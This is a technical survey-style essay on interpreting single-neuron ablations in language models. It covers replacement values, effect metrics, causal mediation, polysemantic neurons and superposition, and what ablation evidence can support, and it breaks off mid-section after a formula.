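# Polysemantic Neurons and the Interpretation of Single-Neuron Ablations

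## Neurons, features and ablation

Researchers use ablation to find out what one part of a trained neural network does. They disable the part, run the network again, and see what gets worse. In research on language models, the part is often a single neuron, one of the many thousands of small numerical units in the model. In a typical case, a researcher notices a neuron that is active on French text, fixes its activation at zero, and runs the model on passages in several languages. The model gets worse at predicting the French passages but barely changes on the rest, and someone calls the unit "the French neuron".

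The measurement in that story may be good, but the name implies that the neuron represents French, and most readers will take it to mean that the neuron represents little else. Neuroscientists have long drawn similar inferences from brain lesions. Millière and Buckner (2024) make this comparison in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* and raise the standard worry that if a network spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to several concepts, then ablating one neuron disturbs more than one concept. Critics made a similar objection to early work that tied individual neurons in language models to sentiment, syntax, bias and particular strings of words. As Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*, these critics argued that nobody could reduce a large model to the sum of such parts.

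Researchers keep making single-neuron claims because true ones would be very useful. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) places its search for meaningful neurons within a wider effort to oversee capable models and diagnose their failures. Such claims could also help people edit models. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, cites a case in which researchers found neurons responsible for trees or windows in an image-generating network and confirmed their role by forcing them off or on. An auditor might also want to know, to take another example from the survey, whether a model refused a request because of an internal concept of toxicity or merely because the request mentioned some demographic group. Two models that refuse for these different reasons could behave identically on a test set and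 very differently outside it.

### How a neuron works

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict each token from the ones before it. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which is the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs. Attention layers, which move information between token positions, alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. The neurons discussed here are the hidden units of the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

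Write $h$ for the residual stream at one token and $x$ for a rescaled copy of it. Neuron $i$ first compares $x$ with its input weights $w_i$, adds a constant $b_i$, and passes the result through a nonlinear function $f$. The layer then adds up the neurons' contributions (a constant term is left out here):

$$a_i = f(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The number $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, and the vector $v_i$ is its output vector. In older designs, $f$ is a function such as GELU, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero. After training, $w_i$, $b_i$ and $v_i$ are fixed and only $a_i$ varies with the text, so the neuron can only add a multiple of $v_i$, whatever the input.

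Many recent models use a gated version of this. The most common is SwiGLU, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, and its activation is a product:

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Suppose the gate term is 4, which Swish turns into about 3.9. If the second term is 2, the activation is about 7.9, and if it is −2, the activation is about −7.9. If the gate term is −4, Swish returns about −0.07, and the activation is close to zero in both cases. So the gate controls how strongly the neuron acts. When the gate is open, the sign of the second term determines whether the layer adds or subtracts the output vector, and these two signs are the neuron's two poles.

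Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, illustrate this with a neuron whose gate opens when the next word is likely to be a verb, and whose other weights concern the word "review". When the gate is open, the neuron promotes "review" if the residual stream already favours that word, and suppresses it further if the stream disfavours it. Ablating the neuron removes both effects, but a researcher who has looked only at the texts with the highest positive activations will have seen only one of them.

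A *feature*, or concept, is a property of the input that a person could recognise, such as "this text is French" or "this is Python code". This is close to the working definition of Gurnee and colleagues, who note that the field has not agreed on one. They also give a reason to expect features to line up with MLP neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes individual units special in a way that individual numbers in the residual stream are not. This does not guarantee that they do line up, since a neuron may be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features, and a model may hold features in superposition, representing more of them than it has neurons.

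### What goes in the neuron's place

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value and running the rest of the model as usual, with the weights unchanged. Researchers mostly choose among three replacement values. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses the neuron's activation on another, randomly chosen input.

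Mueller and colleagues point out that a component's default activation may not be zero, in which case setting it to zero puts the component in an unusual state rather than turning it off. This objection is probably weaker for MLP neurons than for other components, since both GELU and a closed gate bring the activation close to zero anyway.

Mean ablation avoids that objection but raises another. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) observes that mean and resampling ablation remove only the information that varies across the dataset and preserve whatever is constant in it. Two experiments that are both called "mean ablation of the French neuron" can therefore give different results, depending on the text used to compute the mean. The mean over text in many languages will be low, so inserting it removes the French signal. If the researcher averages over French text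 alone, the inserted value is the neuron's usual French value, so the signal remains and the ablation may show almost no effect.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can impair a model. It deletes the information the original activation carried about the current text, and only this effect bears on what the neuron contributed. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers then receive a value that belongs to a different input, or a mixture of values that belongs to no input, and produce wrong outputs.

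To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least damage on a given task. Every constant deletes the same information, so any further damage from zero or the mean must be spoofing. They used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage that the usual methods measured on this task therefore did not come from lost information.

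These components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Overwriting one neuron disturbs a model far less, so the percentages should not be applied to single neurons. Even the best constant will make the French neuron look unimportant again if the researcher fits it on French text only, because the constant should then be close to the neuron's usual French value.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared replacement values on a larger scale, for units inside attention layers. They overwrote a random half of those units in Mistral 7B, an open model that predicted the next token with 60% accuracy when intact. Accuracy fell to 48% with zeros, 50% with means, and 51% with each unit's most common value. It fell to between 18% and 27% with values taken from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text. They also found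 units whose activations cluster around two peaks. The mean for such a unit can lie between the peaks, at a value the unit seldom takes.

Resampling did worst even though it uses only values the units really produce, perhaps partly because ordinary values can form an extraordinary combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the pairs of activations that two neurons produce on natural text fill a disc of radius $r$. If we copy the first neuron's value from an input at the right-hand edge of the disc and the second's from an input at the top edge, each value is within its normal range, but the pair lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. With enough samples, this kind of copying produces combinations outside any shape except a box whose sides run parallel to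 the neuron axes.

Grant and colleagues call a state outside the natural range harmless when later computations ignore it, and "pernicious" when it activates pathways that natural text leaves dormant. In the pernicious case, the loss on French text might rise because the ablation has activated an unrelated pathway. How often this happens in real models is unsettled. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to get ground truth by adding pathways to a pretrained model that have no effect on benchmark prompts. The experimenter then knows which interventions are pernicious and can score detectors against that knowledge.

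### Measures of the effect

The ablation effect is the change in some measure between the intact and the ablated model. For language in general, the usual measure is loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Loss suits the French example, which has no particular question to answer. Accuracy, the share of tokens or answers the model gets right, is easier to understand but cruder. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that accuracy can miss a real contribution that isn't enough to change any answer, or attribute a changed answer entirely to whichever component happened to push it past the threshold.

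If the task has one right answer and an obvious wrong one, researchers often prefer the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most because components add to logits roughly linearly. Probabilities are less linear, so raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The drawback of the logit difference is that it falls both when the right answer's logit falls and when the wrong one's rises, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two separately.

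A fourth measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the model's entire output before and after ablation. If the intact model gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the ablated model gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$. It reflects every change, including improvements and changes unrelated to the task.

The choice of metric can alter the finding. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL that measured the same interventions on MLP layers in two ways. The last token of the subject's name stood out strongly when the effect was measured by probability, but much less when it was measured by logit difference.

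### Ablation as a question about causes

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, provides the general framework. Its standard example is a drug that gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The total effect is everything that taking the drug changes. The indirect effect is the part that comes from taking the aspirin, which is called the *mediator*. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this framework to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with the input text as the drug and a model component as the aspirin.

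They started from the prompt "The nurse said that" and took as their measure $y$ the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". GPT-2 gave 3.1% and 22.4%, so $y$ was about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ was about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change that results from editing the input:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

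This number does not implicate any particular component. For the indirect effect, Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the prompt and gave one neuron the activation that it would have had with "man". (Their neurons are entries in each layer's hidden state, not MLP units.) Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect as a plain difference, where $m$ is the measure, $x$ the input, $z$ the mediator, $z_1$ its natural value and $z_2$ the value that the experimenter imposes:

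$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

In a single-neuron ablation, $z$ is one neuron and $z_2$ is zero, a mean or a resampled value. Li and Janson subtract in the opposite order, so an increase in loss is positive.

The formula does not specify $z_2$, and the choice affects what the indirect effect measures. Vig and colleagues took their $z_2$ from a sentence that differed from the original in one word, so the indirect effect concerned that one difference. An ablation has no such contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on it encode that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest. Ablating a component does damage if the component matters for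 *any* of these things, and the researcher cannot tell which from the size of the damage.

Ablating even a neuron with one clear function can mislead in this way. Mueller and colleagues imagine studying how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects by measuring its preference for "is" over "are" after a singular noun. Ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" could lower that preference on sentences about a dog. The effect would be real, but we would learn nothing general from it about how the model handles agreement.

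## What makes a neuron polysemantic

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines polysemantic neurons as neurons that fire for many unrelated features. It cites a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. An older term, "multifaceted", is broader and covers neurons that fire for many types of features, related or not. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, such as the word "dog", though ablating it can still mislead a researcher.

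The definitions become exact in a simple model of a layer that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Let $f_j$ be the strength of feature $j$ in the current text, with zero meaning that the feature is absent. Each feature pushes the neurons up or down by fixed amounts, and the pushes add up:

$$a_i = \sum_j u_{ij} f_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $u_{ij}$ is what one unit of feature $j$ adds to it. The neuron is monosemantic if exactly one of $u_{i1}, u_{i2}, \dots$ is nonzero. It is polysemantic if several are nonzero and their features are unrelated. In a trained model few of these numbers will be exactly zero, so a researcher has to choose a threshold for treating them as zero. The researcher also has to supply the list of features, and whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on that list more often than one might expect.

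### What counts as one feature

A neuron might fire on text about football, tennis, swimming and every other sport. If the list of features has an entry for each sport, the neuron responds to dozens of features, but they are related, so it is multifaceted rather than polysemantic. If the list has the single entry "sport", the neuron is monosemantic. Either way it is not polysemantic, but only because everyone agrees that sports belong together. A neuron that fires on things people do on Sundays would be more contentious. A researcher who ablates the sports neuron but tests only football text will find damage and may wrongly call it a football neuron.

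A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sparse sum of many learned directions. It automatically produces a list of candidate features, but not necessarily at the right level of detail. Larger autoencoders produce finer lists, and the added detail may reflect the training objective rather than the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, describes a test on artificial data with exactly two true features. A list of 1,000 randomly constructed units scored better on the usual training objective than the best list of two.

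A neuron might fire on the word "bank" whether the text is about lenders or rivers. If features are meanings, the neuron responds to two unrelated features and is polysemantic. But a person could also recognise the property "this token is the word *bank*", and if that counts as a feature, the neuron is monosemantic. Both descriptions are accurate, but they rely on different definitions of "feature".

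A neuron that responds to a conjunction of features can be mistaken for a polysemantic one. Suppose a neuron fires only on recipes in French. It responds to one thing, so it seems monosemantic. But its average activation is higher on French text than on other text, and higher on recipes than on other writing, so a researcher who computes only those averages will think it responds to two unrelated features. Checking French text without recipes, and recipes in other languages, would correct the mistake. The weighted sum above can describe this neuron only if "French recipe" has its own entry, because a sum that is zero for French alone and zero for recipes alone is also zero for both together.

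Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as a feature, and it is hard to say why "French recipe" should count when "animal face or car body" does not. Elhage and colleagues face the same difficulty with "cat" and "car", which they regard as two features, and "cat+car", which they regard as a mixture. They consider three definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, every neuron is trivially monosemantic, since its own activation is such a function. If only properties that people understand count, a neuron that responds to something real but unfamiliar will look polysemantic, as in their example of a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover before chemists do. They prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also means that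 whether a neuron in a small model is polysemantic depends on a larger model that may not exist.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, rely on human judgement to decide whether a neuron has one meaning, because philosophers have long failed to find necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories. In the experiments they build on, people see nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and then guess which of two new images also activates it. This tests whether people can predict the neuron's response, but a neuron can be predictable without having one meaning. Someone who noticed both faces and cars among the nine strongly activating images could still guess correctly. Klindt and colleagues' own score is the average similarity among the five images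 that activate the neuron most, so it would be lower for such a neuron if both faces and cars appeared among the five.

The distinction is still useful, because the neuron that responds to faces and car bodies is polysemantic on any sensible list of features. But a claim that a neuron is monosemantic should come with the list the researcher had in mind.

### Inputs, outputs and superposition

A neuron that fires on two unrelated kinds of text may still serve a single purpose, since its output vector is fixed and it adds a multiple of that vector in both cases. For example, a neuron might fire at the end of a recipe's ingredient list and at the end of a legal signature block, and make a line break more likely in both. Conversely, a neuron could fire only on French text but have an output vector that promotes French words and also suppresses digits. Ablating it would change both sets of predictions,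 and a researcher who had labelled the neuron from its inputs would not have expected the change in digit predictions.

Superposition is a separate concept that applies to a whole layer. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons. The direction of feature $j$ is the list $(u_{1j}, u_{2j}, \dots)$, with one number per neuron. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition with two conditions. The first, interference, is that every feature's direction overlaps with at least one other feature's direction, meaning that the two are not at right angles. The second, recoverability, is that a single decoder can read the strength of every feature from the activations to within a fixed tolerance. If there are more features than neurons, some directions must overlap, because a space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to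 each other.

Shi and colleagues use a rotation to show that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons store two features. Feature A adds 0.71 to both neurons, and feature B subtracts 0.71 from the first and adds 0.71 to the second. Each neuron responds to both features, so if the features are unrelated, both neurons are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are at right angles, so both features can be recovered from the activations. A is 0.71 times their sum, and B is 0.71 times their difference (second minus first). There is no superposition, since the layer has as many neurons as features, and the neurons are polysemantic only because the features don't line up with them.

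MLP neurons have what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis: their separate nonlinearities discourage such rotations without ruling them out.

### Where polysemantic neurons come from

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with $m$ neurons represents $d > m$ features, and each feature changes the activation of at least one neuron. By the pigeonhole principle, at least one neuron responds to two or more features. Elhage and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is inevitable under superposition.

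The argument guarantees only one shared neuron, and it does not show that the features sharing it are unrelated. The most plausible explanation for why unrelated features share neurons is that sharing interferes least with features that rarely appear together. Python code and French recipes can use the same neuron without interfering with each other, whereas two features that often occur in the same sentence would interfere constantly.

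A small example from Shi and colleagues shows how much sharing a neuron can reduce error. One neuron stores two features, each present with probability $p$ independently of the other, by setting $a = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder reads a positive activation as the first feature and a negative one as the second. It fails only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. The features then cancel and the decoder gets both wrong, so the expected error is $2p^2$. If the neuron stored only the first feature, the expected error would be $p$. With $p = 0.01$, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. In the report's terms, each of the neuron's two poles has one feature.

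Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn such arrangements through training. They trained a small network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

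With three features in two dimensions, one can calculate the effect of ablating a shared neuron by hand. Such networks place the three feature directions 120° apart. If feature A has the direction $(1, 0)$, B has $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and C has $(-0.5, -0.87)$, then neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 responds to B and C. The decoder takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and replaces negative results with zero. It recovers a feature perfectly when no other is present. The table gives the decoder's estimates of A, B and C before and after setting one neuron to zero.

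| Feature present | Intact | Neuron 1 ablated | Neuron 2 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Ablating neuron 1 erases A and weakens B and C by a quarter. If the researcher measures only accuracy, by checking which feature has the highest estimate, B and C appear unaffected and neuron 1 seems to represent only A, even though it is polysemantic. Ablating neuron 2 leaves A unchanged and makes B and C indistinguishable, although other activations in the layer still show that one of the two is present.

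Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that, besides arising from superposition, polysemantic neurons can arise by accident, even when there are plenty of neurons for all the features. A network starts with random weights, so each feature lines up slightly better with one neuron than with the others, and training amplifies that difference. If two unrelated features start out best aligned with the same neuron, that neuron may end up representing both. Regularisation that favours sparse activations, or noise in the neurons, can preserve this arrangement.

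The expected number of such collisions is easy to calculate. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, a given pair has the same best neuron with probability $1/m$, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so we should expect

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

collisions at the start of training. For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about 8, despite there being sixteen neurons for every feature. To bring the expected number below one, the layer would need more than 32,640 neurons. Not every collision lasts. In the simplest version of the model, two features keep sharing a neuron only if they push it in opposite directions, which is true of about half the pairs. A researcher who treated the two poles as separate units would then find each of them monosemantic.

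The main weakness of this model is that its training inputs contain one feature at a time, so two features that share a neuron never interfere with each other. If unrelated features sometimes appeared together, training would create some pressure to separate them. This weakness matters less the more rarely unrelated features co-occur in real text, and they may well co-occur very rarely.

Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition, from rotation or from accident. Some evidence does not distinguish between these causes. For instance, Klindt and colleagues found directions in an image network that were more interpretable than its individual neurons, and they take this to be consistent with superposition, but a rotated layer would produce the same result.

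Ablating a shared neuron affects every feature that uses it, whatever caused the sharing, but the cause matters for what a researcher might do next. Widening the layer should help if it has too few neurons, but the collision formula implies that this would remove accidental sharing only slowly.

### The trouble with top examples

Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the ten or twenty texts that activate it most. This method is biased towards finding a single meaning. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on Latin mottos, which make up one text in ten thousand, and 2 on recipes, which make up one in a hundred. The top texts will all be mottos. But recipes account for 25 times as much of the neuron's total activation, and much of the neuron's role in the model may therefore involve recipes.

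Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) documented a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four sources and read the ten sentences from each source that activated a given neuron most. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one source would have confidently given the neuron a misleading label.

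To see how general this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random picks. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences along random directions, each a random mixture of all the neurons, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those sets. Across the four sources, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

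"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" proposes three causes for a neuron seeming to encode different concepts in different datasets. First, the four sources of text occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, which a simple classifier can tell apart, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differ between sources. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the ten most extreme sentences tend to be neighbours and share a topic even if the neuron has nothing to do with it. Third, people are good at finding patterns, and annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 per set on average.

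The result does not show that neuron 221 is polysemantic. Its three apparent meanings may be three neighbourhoods that happen to lie at the edge of the space, and the neuron may represent none of them. Top examples can thus suggest several meanings that a neuron does not have, and they can also make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic.

It is less clear how far this applies to MLP neurons. The "neurons" that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied are the coordinates of BERT's final vector for a whole sentence. The space of these vectors has no privileged basis, so it is not very surprising that the coordinates did no better than random directions. MLP neurons could do better, but the problem with top examples should remain, because it comes from the datasets and the readers as much as from the units. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several datasets, which would expose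 many wrong labels but would not show whether the model uses the neuron as the label suggests.

### Shared words and shared meanings

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ask how much of measured polysemanticity is neurons responding to a word regardless of its meaning. The same neurons may be active for "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside only because both sentences contain the word "bank", but standard measures count this overlap as a sign that the model represents two concepts with one set of neurons.

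Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design. The target words in a pair could be the same or different, and so could their meanings. For example, one pair might use "bank" for a lender and then for a riverside (same word, different meanings), while another might use two synonyms (different words, same meaning). The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which human annotators marked each word's dictionary sense. They selected 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly distinct senses and at least five sentences for each. For every pair, they recorded the MLP activations at the target word and compared the two patterns, mainly by cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that are identical up to scale and 0 for patterns at right angles.

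They summarise the comparison in a lexical ratio, where $M$ is the average similarity in each condition:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

The ratio is easier to interpret if sharing a word adds a fixed amount $L$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds a fixed amount $S$. Their checks suggest that this is roughly true. The ratio is then $R = (L - S)/(L + S)$, and the word's share of the extra similarity is $(1 + R)/2$. A ratio of zero therefore means that word and meaning contribute equally.

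In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to about 65%. Ait Hou and Hwa tested nine models, ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, and in all of them sharing a word produced more similarity than sharing a meaning. The largest, LLaMA-2-70B, had an average ratio of 0.45 across its layers. Repeating the test with three of the models on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns gave the same ordering.

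The finding is solid but partly unsurprising, because a model receives words as input and has to work out their meanings. As a baseline, Ait Hou and Hwa computed the ratio for the word vectors that enter the first layer, which was 0.71 for GPT-2. Only the first layer's ratio exceeds that figure, and only slightly, so later layers reduce the influence of the word. The synonym condition may also understate the effect of meaning, since dictionary synonyms are often only loosely interchangeable and only 251 of the 407 words had one in the collection.

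Ait Hou and Hwa's results so far show that shared words explain much of the overlap between activation patterns, but perhaps only a tenth of the neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic. They looked at pairs of inputs that activate flagged neurons and found that about 57% of the pairs shared a word, though this figure applies only to inputs containing words with several meanings. When they corrected the score for word form, they reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction considers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

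They found the same confound in sparse autoencoders, where between 18% and 36% of the active units did not distinguish the two senses of a word. One unit responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". They interpret it as encoding word form, but it is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly be detecting any particular word.

Ait Hou and Hwa sorted neurons by how strongly their activations separate a word's two senses, to test whether the distinction has causal consequences. They divided the gap between a neuron's average activations on the two senses by its typical spread within a sense. They called neurons with a value above 2 sense-selective, and those with a value below 0.5 and above-median activation sense-blind. Fewer than 1% of neurons in GPT-2 were sense-selective.

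They then mean-ablated groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2, across all layers at once, at the position of the target word. The results cover 53 words. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so an increase means the model got worse. They define specificity as the absolute difference between the changes in perplexity on the two senses.

| Neurons ablated | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
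|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change on sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones. This ratio matches the average specificity of the two selective groups divided by that of the sense-blind group. Most of it comes from sense B, which alone gives a ratio of 10.5, compared with 2.8 for sense A.

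The random control further weakens the case for sense A. Removing 142 random neurons improved the model on both senses, and the improvement on sense A (0.64) was larger than the damage from removing the neurons selective for sense A (0.55). Because the definition of specificity ignores the direction of the changes, the random group also had a higher specificity score than the sense-blind group, even though removing it harmed neither sense. The table gives no error ranges, so it is hard to say whether the result for sense A is more than noise, but the result for sense B is much harder to dismiss.

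Other measurements agree with the table. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output distribution three to five times as much as ablating a matched group of sense-blind or random neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the factor was only 1.2 to 2.1. All of these results come from ablating groups, so they do not show what any one neuron contributes. If ablating a group of 142 neurons raises perplexity by 2.62 on one sense, the increase could come from a few of them or from all of them together.

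The label "sense-blind" can mislead, because a neuron that barely distinguishes two meanings on its own can evidently help to distinguish them in combination with others. In a separate test with 20 nouns, a classifier given only GPT-2's sense-blind neurons picked the right sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 88.3% for one given every neuron and 89.8% for one given only the sense-selective neurons.

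## From an ablation effect to a claim about a concept

When a researcher ablates a neuron, sees the model get worse on French text and calls the unit "the French neuron", the name depends on an argument with several steps. Written out, the argument is:

1. Ablating the neuron makes the model worse on French text.
2. The neuron was active on that text because the text was French, and not because of something that tends to accompany French.
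3. Ablating the neuron has a negligible effect on all other text.
4. The model got worse because it lost the information that the text was French, and not because the ablation disrupted it in some general way.
5. Therefore, the neuron represents French.

A typical experiment measures the harm on French text and on some comparison text, often English. These measurements support the claim about French and a small part of the claim about all other text, and researchers usually assume the rest.

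Even if all four premises are true, they may not be enough to establish the conclusion. Millière and Buckner list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories place on a representation. The activation must carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and be capable of *mis*representing the feature. Ablation mainly tests the second condition. To test for misrepresentation, a researcher could hold the neuron at the value it usually takes on French text while the model reads English. If the neuron represents French, the model should treat the English passage as French, for instance by giving more probability to French words.

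### Objections and tests

Removing any part of a model may do some harm, so a drop in performance on French text needs a baseline. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use one for circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They zero a task's circuit, then zero a random set of components of the same size and mix of types, and count only the difference in accuracy. For a single neuron, the natural baseline is a sample of other neurons from the same layer that are about as active on French text. Zeroing a neuron that is already inactive on French text has no effect there, so having a larger effect than a sample of inactive neurons would prove very little.

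The second premise fails if the neuron responds to a correlate of the concept. French text is full of accented letters, prices in euros and names like Marseille, so a neuron that detects accents will be active on most of it. Researchers can test for this by breaking the correlation, using French passages stripped of their accents and English passages full of words like "café". Language and culture are also correlated, since most text about French culture is probably in French. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by zeroing several groups of neurons in turn, including those specific to a language, to a culture alone, and to both.

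Polysemantic neurons are mainly a problem for the third premise, that the ablation has a negligible effect on everything else. The culture study presents its results in a good format for testing this, a grid in which each row is a group of ablated neurons, each column is a set of test texts, and each cell gives the change in perplexity. If the neurons are specific, the large changes should lie on the diagonal, where the neurons and the texts belong to the same culture. The study reports minimal effects off the diagonal and a negligible effect from ablating random neurons.

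But every column in such a grid is a language or a culture. A neuron that responds to both French culture and chemical formulas would produce the same grid as one that responds to French culture alone. The grid shows that the neurons distinguish between cultures, but not that they do nothing else. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that some of its neurons for particular programming languages may have other functions that the study did not examine, even though they passed a causal test.

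Li and Subramani used more varied tasks, from addition to school science questions. They measured how much more accuracy on a task fell when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks, on average. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, this specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another.

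Circuits made of individual MLP neurons did much better on this test, but they varied widely between examples of the same task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. So a researcher who finds that a neuron matters on a few addition problems should not expect it to matter on most others.

The remaining objection is that the model got worse on French because the ablation disrupted it generally. This is a particular concern for features the model has learned less well. If a model was trained on much less French than English, almost any disturbance may show up first in French. A researcher can check whether other ablations that do the same total damage also affect French most. A researcher can also examine the errors. Losing the information that the text is French should shift probability to words from other languages,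 whereas general disruption will probably spread it over all sorts of words.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where this objection held. The researchers zeroed units they had identified as syntactic and compared the result with zeroing five random samples of units. In one of their two groups of models, ablating hidden-state units damaged performance broadly, rather than specifically affecting grammatical knowledge. However, ablating the selected attention and MLP neurons together produced a targeted drop of about 3%.

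### What an average effect hides

The third premise is also hard to test because a neuron's other features may be rare. Suppose that at most one feature drives the neuron at a time, and that ablating the neuron does nothing when no feature drives it. Let $p_j$ be the share of a dataset in which feature $j$ drives the neuron, and let $e_j$ be the average increase in loss that the ablation causes there. The average effect on the whole dataset is then

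$$\bar{e} = \sum_j p_j e_j$$

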